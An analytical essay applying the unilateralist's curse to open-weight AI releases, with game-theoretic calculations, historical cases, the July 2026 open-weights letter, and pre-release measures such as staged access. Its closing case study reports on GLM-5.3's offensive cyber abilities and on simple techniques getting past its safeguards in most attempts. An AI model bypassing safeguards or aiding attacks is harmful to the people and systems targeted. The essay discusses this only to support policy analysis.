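Her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, so she should imagine that they do. Their silence would mean four bad signals against her one good one. A good signal triples the odds that the act is good, and a bad signal divides them by three. Starting from even odds, she gets 3 × (1/3)^4, or 1 to 27. The act then has a 1 in 28 chance of being good, or 3.6 per cent, so she should stay silent despite her good signal. Rational agents who want the same thing can't all simply follow their signals, because each would then have a reason to stop.

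Rational agents would still sometimes act. Suppose the other four stay silent whatever signals they get. Their silence then carries no information, so an agent with a good signal should act, because her signal alone makes the act 75 per cent likely to be good. But the others can reason the same way, and once they start acting on their signals again, their silence becomes informative and she should hold back.

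In the symmetric equilibrium, where all agents follow the same strategy and none could do better by changing theirs alone, each stays silent on a bad signal and acts on a good one only with a certain probability. At that probability, an agent with a good signal expects acting and staying silent to turn out equally well. The probability is 43 per cent with five agents and about 15 per cent with fifteen.

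Five agents who always follow their signals carry out a harmful act 76 per cent of the time, but five rational agents in equilibrium do so only 43 per cent of the time. As the number of rational agents grows without limit, the figure settles at about 42 per cent. Adding agents therefore makes disaster nearly inevitable only if they naively follow their signals.

However, five rational altruists who can't talk to each other do slightly worse than one of them deciding alone. They now miss a good act 14 per cent of the time, which the naive agents almost never did. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, they err in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for one agent alone and about 10 per cent for a majority vote of the five.

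Their caution also makes them miss many good acts when harm matters more than missed benefits. Suppose each agent wants to be at least 70 per cent sure that the act is good. In equilibrium, the agents then let through only 14 per cent of harmful acts, but they miss 63 per cent of good ones. Voting or sharing evidence avoids most of this loss, so the rational-agent argument supports cooperation almost as strongly as the unilateralist's curse does.

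The equilibrium is also unlikely to last. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy identical agents can share is an equilibrium, but only a weak one if it involves chance. If one agent starts acting on every good signal while the others carry on as before, the expected outcome is neither better nor worse, so she has no reason to do this or to avoid it. If all five do it, they get the naive result again. Armstrong adds that agents could plausibly do better if they had different roles, which they can't arrange without some prior agreement. The tallest-decides rule is an example of such an arrangement.

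Experiments can partly show whether real people reason like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six played a game modelled on a jury. Under the unanimity rule, many players voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also cites a study of federal auctions in which companies bid very rationally. These results are encouraging, but companies in auctions can learn from many sales and see what they have won. A developer decides about a new frontier model once or twice a year, and most of the consequences happen to other people.

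### How well the model fits AI developers

A mistaken estimate matters less if somebody can catch it later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. He argues that the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though the curse might seem to be a reason for caution when many competitors are looking for such drugs, because the long process that follows exists largely to find side effects. He argues that the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three, but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

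The open-weight models of 2026 are much closer to the case he had in mind, because nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. Petropoulos and colleagues write that developers rely on their own judgement when deciding whether to release a model, with no shared standards to guide them. This describes most releases well, though it is slightly too strong for China, where the state could probably have stopped Kimi K3.

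The agents in the standard model of the unilateralist's curse care only about the common good, but developers also want to make money. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a private developer that weighs its profit against only a share of the harm it causes, whereas a social planner would count all the harm and everybody's benefits. Suppose a release earns the developer 2, benefits others by 3 and does harm worth 10. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it gains 1, although the release makes the world worse off by 5. It would release the model even with perfect information, so this problem is separate from the curse.

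A bias shared by all developers adds to the problem of random error. Suppose V is −1 and commercial interest adds 0.5 to every developer's estimate, whether deliberately or through wishful thinking. Each developer then publishes 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five publishes 84 per cent of the time. A majority vote errs 17 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent without the bias, because voting cancels random errors but not shared bias.

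Profit can also push towards secrecy. A company that earns more by selling access than by giving weights away may withhold a model that would do a great deal of good. But one developer is enough to make such a model public, so the outcome depends mostly on the company with the strongest combination of optimism and commercial interest in openness. That company may have judged the risks quite accurately and simply have more to gain from openness than its rivals, in which case "the most optimistic developer" is a slightly misleading name for it.

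In the model, agents make independent errors, but developers' errors are probably correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still go wrong together if they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods. AI developers read the same research and run many of the same tests. If a standard biology test fails to detect a dangerous ability, every developer relying on that test will miss it.

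If all five developers make exactly the same error, they all publish or all hold back. A model worth −1 is then released 16 per cent of the time, the same as with a single developer, so the curse disappears. If shared errors account for half the variance in each estimate, the model is released about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when errors are independent. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, and the usual calculation, which assumes independent errors, overstates it for AI.

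Correlated errors weaken the remedies too. If half the variance in errors is shared, a majority vote of five agents is wrong about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when errors are independent. If the errors are identical, the vote is wrong 16 per cent of the time, the same as one agent deciding alone. An agent who learns that four others have stayed silent should also give that less weight if all four relied on the same report. The better response to shared errors is to get different evidence, for example from testers who use other methods.

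The model assumes that everyone is trying to estimate the same true value V, but some disagreements come from different priorities rather than errors. If one company cares more about access in poor countries and another about the small chance of a pandemic, they may agree on every fact and still disagree about publication. The company most in favour will still decide, and publication will still be more likely when there are more companies. But that company isn't mistaken, so the complaint against it has to be that it imposed its own values on other people.

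N is the number of developers that could publish an equivalent model, including companies that have chosen not to. It is small because very few organisations can train a frontier model. In 2024 the American telecommunications agency NTIA named seven developers that had published weights, though not always those of their best models. Zhang notes that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss on one of OpenAI's biology tests in August 2025, so at least three developers could have released a model at that level.

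The problem remains even when N is small. In the example with V at −1, the probability of a harmful release is already 40 per cent with three developers, and N grows over time. When a closed developer first reaches a new level of ability, it is the only one that could publish, but other companies catch up within months and each makes its own estimate. If enough developers eventually catch up, one of them will probably publish even a fairly harmful model. The curse then mainly affects how early the release comes, which still matters if defenders need the time.

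The principle of conformity is harder to follow when other developers have commercial reasons to hold back. Under the principle, a developer takes the silence of others as evidence that they thought the act was harmful. But Anthropic sells access to Fable 5, so it would have a reason to keep the weights private even if it thought that publishing them would be very good for the world. A developer that sees several closed companies holding back should not conclude that each of them has judged publication harmful. It would have to ask them and decide whether to believe their answers.

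In the basic model, the act is the same whoever performs it, and one developer acting is enough to produce the full effect. In practice, each developer releases a different AI model, with its own strengths and safeguards. The basic model fits best if the "act" is the first open release at a new level of ability, because later releases at that level usually change much less. Developers do compare their AI models with those already available, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, but that is different from asking why nobody else has released one yet.

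The risk of a harmful release grows as developers reach new levels. If five naive developers face four new levels in succession, and the first release at each would be worth −1, the probability of at least one harmful release is 97 per cent. But people also learn from earlier releases. If experience halves the typical error, the probability at any one level falls from 58 to 11 per cent. Better evidence is therefore a very effective remedy, and it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. However, experience with one level may be a poor guide to the next, especially if the next brings an ability that no public model has had.

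A vote among developers would stop the most optimistic one from deciding alone, but very few of the people a release affects are developers. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which three agents could act and two are in favour, while almost all the millions of people affected are opposed. They think it might be morally better to hold, or imagine, a vote among everyone affected. Limiting the vote to those who can act also skews it, because a company that thought powerful open models were a bad idea may never have built one and so would have no vote.

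*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that outsiders in a wider vote may lack information that nobody can give them without performing the act. This is less serious for models than for dangerous recipes, because outsiders can use a model or read independent test results before anyone publishes the weights. But most people would still have to rely on experts, who disagree.

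The earlier version also contains an objection that applies directly to AI: helping a powerful group to coordinate can be bad for everyone outside it. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could break it up by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to stick together. The leading closed developers would gain commercially if open models disappeared, so if they agreed that nobody should publish, outsiders would have good reason to suspect their decision, even if it was correct.

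It also isn't clear what to do about a developer that wants to vote on a release but intends to publish whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of five countries deciding on a climate project, and suggest that it may be fair to exclude a country that won't be bound by the vote. Excluding it may give it a reason to cooperate next time. But the excluded country can still carry out the project, and if it is the most optimistic of the five, the vote restrains only the four that were less likely to act anyway.

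## The case that progress depends on acting without permission

A rule that made people slower to act alone would also have slowed some people whom almost everyone now admires. Bostrom and colleagues concede this about their own principle of conformity. They "backtest" it by asking how history would have gone if everyone had followed it, and find it far from clear that the world would be better off. Much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries were hostile and whose institutions tried to stop them.

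Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people cleared to read the study presumably thought leaking it would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have had to keep quiet. An earlier version of the paper raised the same problem about Galileo, who under the principle might have had to obey the Catholic Church and stop arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

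Ellsberg's leak is a less damaging counterexample to the principle than it seems. Under the principle, other people's silence counts as a sign that they judged the act harmful. But Ellsberg's colleagues would have risked their careers and perhaps their freedom by leaking, and some had helped run the war. Their silence was therefore poor evidence of what they thought was good for the country, and he could reasonably have given it little weight.

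### Pressure that already exists

The objection doesn't depend on Ellsberg, because people already face plenty of pressure not to act alone, whether or not philosophers recommend it. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, many people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. Loyalty to friends and fear of lawsuits, lost promotions or prison also hold people back. Finding a better way of doing something is hard too, so most people never have an idea that anyone might suppress. If all this already prevents too many good acts, a rule that makes people more hesitant will do harm.

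The earlier example of five developers shows how much harm the principle of conformity can do when social pressure already discourages publication. If each developer publishes whenever her estimate is above zero, an act worth −1 goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. Suppose social pressure makes each publish only if her estimate is above 1. The harmful act then goes ahead 11 per cent of the time, and the group misses an act worth +1 only 3 per cent of the time, so the pressure has removed most of the curse. If the developers also apply the principle of conformity and raise the threshold to 2, the harmful act almost never happens, but they miss the good one 42 per cent of the time.

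Bostrom and colleagues accept this reasoning. They suggest that past scholars deferred far too much to authority, in which case the curse may have helped humanity by counteracting that deference. They also think the pressure to defer has weakened since the Enlightenment, at least in science, where people now win prizes for being original and first.

It is hard to compare developers of open-weight models in 2026 to Galileo, because most of the pressure on them seems to favour publishing. A company that releases a strong model gets customers, many derivative models and, in China, praise from the government. The threat of American sanctions after Kimi K3 discouraged publishing, though it didn't stop the release. The leading closed laboratories hold back their best models, but they earn money by doing so.

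Defenders of unilateral action also ask critics to name a specific harm instead of warning generally about acting alone. This is good advice, because the general warning applies equally to someone who publishes a program for sorting film reviews. A test showing that a model can break into a company network gives the developer something to check and answer. The advice works less well for harms that nobody has thought of yet. Some defenders add that people already understand the danger where caution is needed, as with weapons, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI models are.

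### Is the record as good as it looks?

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that mavericks' good record is partly an illusion, because people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme. If so, selective memory is a weaker objection than it sounds. Suppose one act in fifty does good worth 100 and the other 49 each do harm worth 1. People who remember mainly the successes will overestimate how often mavericks succeed, but the fifty acts together still do a net good of 51.

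Open release could have the opposite pattern, with many moderate benefits and a small chance of an enormous loss. A long run of harmless releases would then be poor evidence about the next one, because such a run would be likely whether the chance of disaster was tiny or merely small.

They also suggest that the principle might have allowed Ellsberg to act if the imagined vote had included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know what the government was hiding. This works quite well for Ellsberg, because the government was hiding the information from the public. It wouldn't have helped Galileo, since a vote among everyone in seventeenth-century Italy would surely have gone against him. And if people can choose the voters after they know the outcome, they can make the principle fit any case.

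### Systems that run on optimism

Armstrong explains why so much individual overconfidence does society no harm. A market needs people who pursue ideas that most others think worthless, even though most of those ideas are. A founder who is told she will probably fail is hearing the truth, but everyone else can still be glad she tries. Courts, politics and universities also rely on contests between biased people to produce decent results.

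Acting without permission works in a market partly because a founder who is wrong mainly loses her own and her investors' money, and her company closes. The market doesn't remove harmful open-weight models in the same way. A model that helps fraudsters may also be a commercial success, and its weights will still work if its developer goes bankrupt.

Armstrong makes exceptions where he thinks society has no such protection. For rare but extreme harms, he cites experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on colleagues with similar priorities, which is how science handles ordinary safety problems. There was little data on the chance of a pandemic, so estimates depended heavily on assumptions and varied widely, which is when the curse is worst. For weak regulation, he cites leaded petrol. No government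 in the 1920s was equipped to catch that kind of pollution, so the inventor should have taken much more care.

Armstrong worries mainly about large companies releasing new technologies, because they can give a product to many people before any regulator reacts. He thinks smaller companies need to worry less because governments can more easily regulate their products away afterwards. Open weights are an exception, because once other people have copied a model, no regulator can reach it, even if it came from a start-up, as Kimi K3 did.

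### Permissionless innovation

The best-known political version of the case is the doctrine of permissionless innovation. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) defines it as the view that the law should let people experiment with new technologies by default and deal with any problems later, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Adam Thierer was then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. His talk *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) compares the idea with a remark by Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and rear admiral, that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission.

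Thierer argues that innovation does more for long-term human well-being than anything else, and that people learn to use new things safely by trial and error. He concludes that opponents of an invention should have to prove concrete harm instead of imagining worst cases, and that even then governments should prefer flexible remedies after the fact to controls in advance. He also points out that going without a new technology is dangerous, because existing hazards keep hurting people it might have saved. These people are easy to ignore, since nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a hospital had been able to run a better model on its own records.

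Governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and Thierer accepts that precaution can make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Publishing weights is irreversible, and a cyberattack or an epidemic is tangible. Whether the harm is catastrophic depends on the model. It may not be immediate, because someone might find a dangerous use for a model a year after its release.

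"Highly probable" seems the wrong test for catastrophes. A release with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people would cause 10,000 deaths on average, yet the risk would not meet this test because the disaster is unlikely. Thierer also wants governments to weigh costs against benefits in each case, and that calculation would count the 10,000 deaths. So his general method suits unlikely disasters better than his list of conditions does.

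Trial and error also requires that someone can stop the trial. A developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights, so the argument from trial and error supports launching a closed model early more clearly than publishing the weights.

The doctrine concerns permission from governments, so it allows a good deal of voluntary restraint. Thierer writes that precaution may be far wiser when people and businesses choose it than when the law imposes it on everybody. A developer could oppose every licence and ban and still follow the principle of conformity when deciding whether to release its own weights.

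### Four acts that nobody approved

History is more useful here if we ask the same questions about each case: whether anyone could undo the act, who was harmed, how others could respond, and what the act achieved.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and the government investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in 1996 without charging him.

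Also in 1991, Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, put the first version of the Linux operating system online. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Linux now runs over 96 per cent of the world's top million servers and all of the 500 leading supercomputers.

In 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The few governments that knew the mechanism had kept it secret, but the magazine's staff pieced it together. They thought this secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. The American government had obtained a court order against publication, but dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information.

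In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits became the country's most hated pest and ruined large areas of farmland.

| Act | Could anyone undo it? | Who bore the cost? | How could others respond? | What did it achieve? |
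|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | No, but users could drop it | Mainly sellers of rival systems | Anyone could correct the code | The software on most servers |
| PGP | No | Police, and victims of criminals who used it | Police could look for evidence elsewhere | Private messages for ordinary people, including dissidents |
| Hydrogen-bomb article | No | Possibly everyone, if it helped a country build the bomb | Governments could still control nuclear materials | Debate about secrecy; its effect on the spread of weapons is unknown |
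| Rabbits | No | Farmers and native wildlife | Fences and poison, then a virus from 1950 that worked less well as rabbits became resistant | Some hunting |

Nobody could undo any of the four acts, so irreversibility alone doesn't separate the good ones from the bad, and the other questions are more useful for that. Linux did little harm to outsiders, and its users could fix its flaws. The rabbits did other people a great deal of harm, and the first really effective response came about 90 years later. Readers of *The Progressive* learned how a bomb works but still had no plutonium, which may be why the article did no obvious damage.

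An open-weight model has something in common with each of these. Like PGP, it is a file that governments can't easily contain once people have copied it. But PGP mainly protects its user and can't break into anyone's computer, whereas a capable model can help with both defence and attack. The need for processors offers some of the protection that the need for plutonium did, though anyone with a credit card can rent processors. As with the rabbits, much of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the release.

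Some of the mavericks also took a large personal risk. Ellsberg went on trial, and Zimmermann spent years under criminal investigation. Someone who risks prison will probably act only if she is very sure the act is right, so the danger has much the same effect as the higher threshold that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Austin ran no such risk and expected to enjoy himself. Developers that publish weights to win customers are more like Austin in this respect, although Torvalds risked nothing either and his decision turned out very well.

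Four cases can't show whether unilateral acts generally do more good than harm. They are here because they are famous and differ in interesting ways, and a different selection could make mavericks look much better or much worse. The set also leaves out everyone who could have acted but held back. In 1939, for example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other scientists did the same. Such restraint usually leaves no record, and people know about Rotblat's only because he changed his mind when war broke out and then set off Britain's atomic bomb project. A fair test would need a list of every occasion when someone could have acted alone, including those when nobody did, and no such list exists.

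### The letter of July 2026

Much of the American technology industry has made this case for AI. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's three-page open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that reports of a renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models had appeared four days earlier, though the letter mentions neither China nor any Chinese company.

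The letter opens with the open-source software pioneers of the 1980s, who published their code when most people thought software would advance only if companies tightly controlled it. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories believe America faces a similar choice with AI. They argue that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, that competition spreads the gains more widely, and that customers avoid depending on a single supplier.

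The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that a ban would be the wrong response, since defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed models would be single points of failure. It calls on the government to fund shared data and testing tools, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that companies may have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying from closed models.

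This argument is mainly about law. Even if its signatories are right that the government shouldn't ban open weights, that doesn't settle whether a particular developer should publish a particular model. Similarly, someone who opposes a ban on importing animals may still think Austin shouldn't have imported rabbits from England.

### Who signed it

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, the server maker Dell, several software and security companies, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation. The signatories that develop models, including Meta and Mistral, already published weights. Tom's Hardware describes the signatories as companies that don't sell access to closed frontier models, which is doubtful for Microsoft, whose cloud business resells access to OpenAI's models.

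OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 a day later. Amazon, Intel and AMD were among them, but Anthropic was not.

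Axios observes that a company's business is a good predictor of its position. Besides selling more chips, Nvidia benefits, as Artzi notes, when many companies train and run models and none is large enough to develop its own chips. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that Meta undercut closed rivals by publishing Llama, without hurting its own advertising business. The newspaper also finds OpenAI's position awkward, since OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of violating its terms of use by distilling its models. That position is less awkward than it looks because the letter distinguishes ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, though it doesn't define the boundary between them.

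OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because cheap open models threaten its prices while it prepares to sell shares to the public. It may have signed out of conviction. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). But signing also required little of OpenAI, because the letter commits nobody to publish anything. Both OpenAI and Google still keep their best models closed.

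Anthropic has interests too. It sells closed models, and Hindustan Times points out that the policies Anthropic prefers, such as chip export controls, favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

Many of the signatories stand to gain in similar ways, so the number of signatures should count for less. As with a vote among biased developers, adding another hundred names doesn't correct for a shared bias. The letter's arguments may still be good, since a chip maker can give good reasons for a policy that increases chip sales.

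### Are open weights like open-source software?

The comparison with Linux holds for most of what the letter says about access and competition. Anyone can download the model, adapt it, run it privately and switch between hosts. Outsiders can test it for as long as they like without asking the developer. Well-informed people have also been wrong about openness before. Microsoft once opposed open-source software and now owns GitHub, the main website for sharing it. In *Tech leaders issue letter to train Uncle Sam* (Healey, 2026), Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-technology group OpenUK, says this history shows that Microsoft understands the power of open technology.

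PGP, though, is a closer precedent for resisting government restrictions than the software of the 1980s. The early open-source programmers mostly had to overcome commercial habits, whereas officials tried to stop PGP from spreading because of security concerns. They eventually relaxed the rules, and the disaster that some of them had feared didn't happen. The letter might have been more persuasive with this example, although a sceptic could still reply that encryption doesn't help anyone make a virus.

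*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares openly released AI models with open-source software, using Meta's Llama models as its example. Much of the success of open-source software comes from how people develop it. When Intel or AMD improves the part of Linux that runs on its chips, it sends the change back to the main project, and everyone gets it. Programmers can also take existing code in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its operating systems from open-source projects.

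Neither practice carries over well to open weights. A programmer can read a line of code, see what it does and propose a better one, but nobody can read billions of weights this way. Without the training data, an outsider also can't rebuild the model to fix a fault. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta couldn't have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares further training of a finished model to adopting an adult stray dog, which an owner can retrain somewhat but can't raise from a puppy.

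A developer who has only an open model's weights can still distil it into a new model with a different basic design, though some ability will probably be lost. Nobel and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that such a change is impossible with the weights alone. People have also derived hundreds of thousands of models from Qwen, which shows that they can do a great deal by fine-tuning, but these are mostly adaptations of what Alibaba made, not successors to it.

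The letter relies most on the comparison when it discusses safety. Open-source programmers like to say that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. Openness does help people find faults in a model, and Nobel and colleagues agree that outside researchers can discover biases and weaknesses that a closed company might miss or keep quiet about. But openness helps much less with repairing those faults. Researchers may notice that a model overuses the word "delve", for example, but without the training data they can only guess at the cause.

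More basically, the open-source method of finding and fixing problems relies on users who want the problems fixed. A security flaw in Linux mostly endangers people who run Linux, so they have every reason to install the repair. But a model's ability to plan a cyberattack endangers people who may never have used the model, and the person running it has no reason to remove that ability.

The signatories would reply that defenders can use the same models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter three days after it appeared. He agreed with much of what it said about access, competition and customers' control, and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. But he denied that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials,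 while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Astral Codex Ten calls this ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Both sides of the debate over open release are predicting whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and the answer could easily differ between hacking and biology, because a company can repair its software within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can repair the human immune system that fast.

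The R Street Institute, where Thierer now works, makes a different argument. It says that restricting access to a model doesn't stop others from getting the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its strongest hacking model, only to a few selected organisations. Within weeks, according to the institute, the security companies Vidoc and Aisle had achieved comparable results on the same software by combining older open-weight models. The institute concludes that restricting one model may control only who can use an ability easily.

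But ease of use matters a lot. Vidoc and Aisle are expert companies, and they were working on software in which Mythos had already found flaws. A criminal without their skills might need a model that does most of the work, and GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview in CAISI's Chrome tests. The institute's example also weakens the letter's claim that defenders need open models as capable as the attackers'. If experts can find the same flaws with older open models, the most skilled defenders have less need for developers to release the newest ones.

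## What developers can do before they publish weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model, show it to outsiders, warn the makers of software it can break into, and widen access in steps. The developer can therefore delay release without keeping the weights private for good. The trouble with open release is that one fallible developer decides for everyone, so it makes sense to judge each measure by whether it improves the developer's estimate of the harm, whether it gives anyone else a say, and whether it restrains a less careful rival.

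| Measure | What the developer does | Better estimate? | A say for others? | Restrains a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Tries to make its own model dangerous | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Lets independent testers try too | Yes | Only if a bad result stops the release | No |
| Release threshold | States beforehand which results would stop publication | No, but bad results become harder to explain away | Only if outsiders set or check it | Only if the rival adopts it |
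| Structured access | Gives chosen users controlled use without the weights | Yes | A little, through what they report | No |
| Staged release | Widens access in steps, with tests between them | Yes | A little | No |
| Advance warning | Tells software makers about flaws the model finds | A little | No | No, but repairs work against the rival's model too |
| Agreements with hosts | Asks hosting companies to check customers or models | A little | Yes, for the hosts | Yes, if a host treats all models alike |

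A developer can do little by itself about a careless rival, and advance warning comes closest to solving that problem.

### Tests, audits and thresholds

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it dangerous to test the worst case. Tse and colleagues want such testing to become a necessary step for frontier open-weight releases. Testers have to alter the weights, as an attacker would. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to estimate, before training begins, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with model size.

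Outside auditors need the weights as well. A developer that keeps its weights private has a reason to refuse, since a leak could ruin its business. A company about to publish them has little reason to object, provided it trusts the auditor to keep them safe for a few weeks. Auditors who use different methods can also catch errors that several developers share. But an audit gives somebody else a say only if a bad result can stop the release, even when the developer disagrees with it.

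Stating a threshold for worrying test results in advance helps a developer avoid wishful thinking. Without one, a company that has promised a model to its customers will find it easier to explain away a worrying result. But the developer still chooses the threshold and can move it later.

### Widening access in steps

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights. In February it announced the model but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave OpenAI time to study the smaller versions, but it didn't bind other developers, and two young researchers published their own replica before OpenAI released the full model.

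In a staged release, the developer can reverse every step except the last, publishing the weights, so the earlier steps are a fairly low-risk way to learn. The approach makes sense only if the developer might withhold the weights because of what it learns.

Structured access can also continue indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model but never hold the weights. Some studies of how a model works inside require direct access to the weights, and for these they suggest that a developer could let approved researchers download them, much as UK Biobank gives health data only to researchers it has vetted.

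Approved downloads are much riskier than sandboxes because, as with the unilateralist's curse, any one recipient can make the weights public. If 200 researchers receive the file and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, through carelessness or on principle, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks within about a week.

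### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the fullest recent test of these measures. Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. According to a repost on TraeAI, the company wrote that the model's abilities would help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks".

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Axios reports that this training included practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A developer that relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 because the base model was the same would have badly underestimated that capability. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in training.

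Z.ai reported these results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, six-hour budget) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The model card lists Anthropic's model as Fable 5 "with fallback", meaning that another model takes over when the safeguards are triggered. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, call it Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and add that nobody had independently verified the scores. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little because it is less than one point in a single run. The large gap between GLM-5.3 and K3 in building attacks matters more. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's general index,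 so a developer that judged marginal risk by overall ability would have missed that gap.

Accounts differ on who could use the model before the weights came out. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access, in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model as available to subscribers from $18 a month and to customers' own software. Tse and colleagues write that this wider access came only after the partners' evaluation. If subscribers had access from the start, that isn't necessarily a fault, since a developer can learn from a hosted launch before it publishes the weights.

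The release of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative with 320 billion weights, is harder to defend. Z.ai published its weights under the MIT licence, apparently while it was still holding back the larger model's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the Flash release and describes the larger model's as still to come. The public therefore seems to have had a related model while partners were still checking the larger one.

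Z.ai also warned defenders. It said its models, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. The company had publicly disclosed 53 at launch and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. Secrecy normally gives programmers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Publishing the weights shortens that time, because attackers can use the same model to search the same code.

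The weights appeared on 25 August, three days before the deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports a wait of about two weeks. Hugging Face's listing, *GLM-5.3* (2026), showed 442,000 downloads by early September.

### What outsiders found

Anthropic published its own tests of the model on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulations, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The paper concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, but says it can also help defenders.

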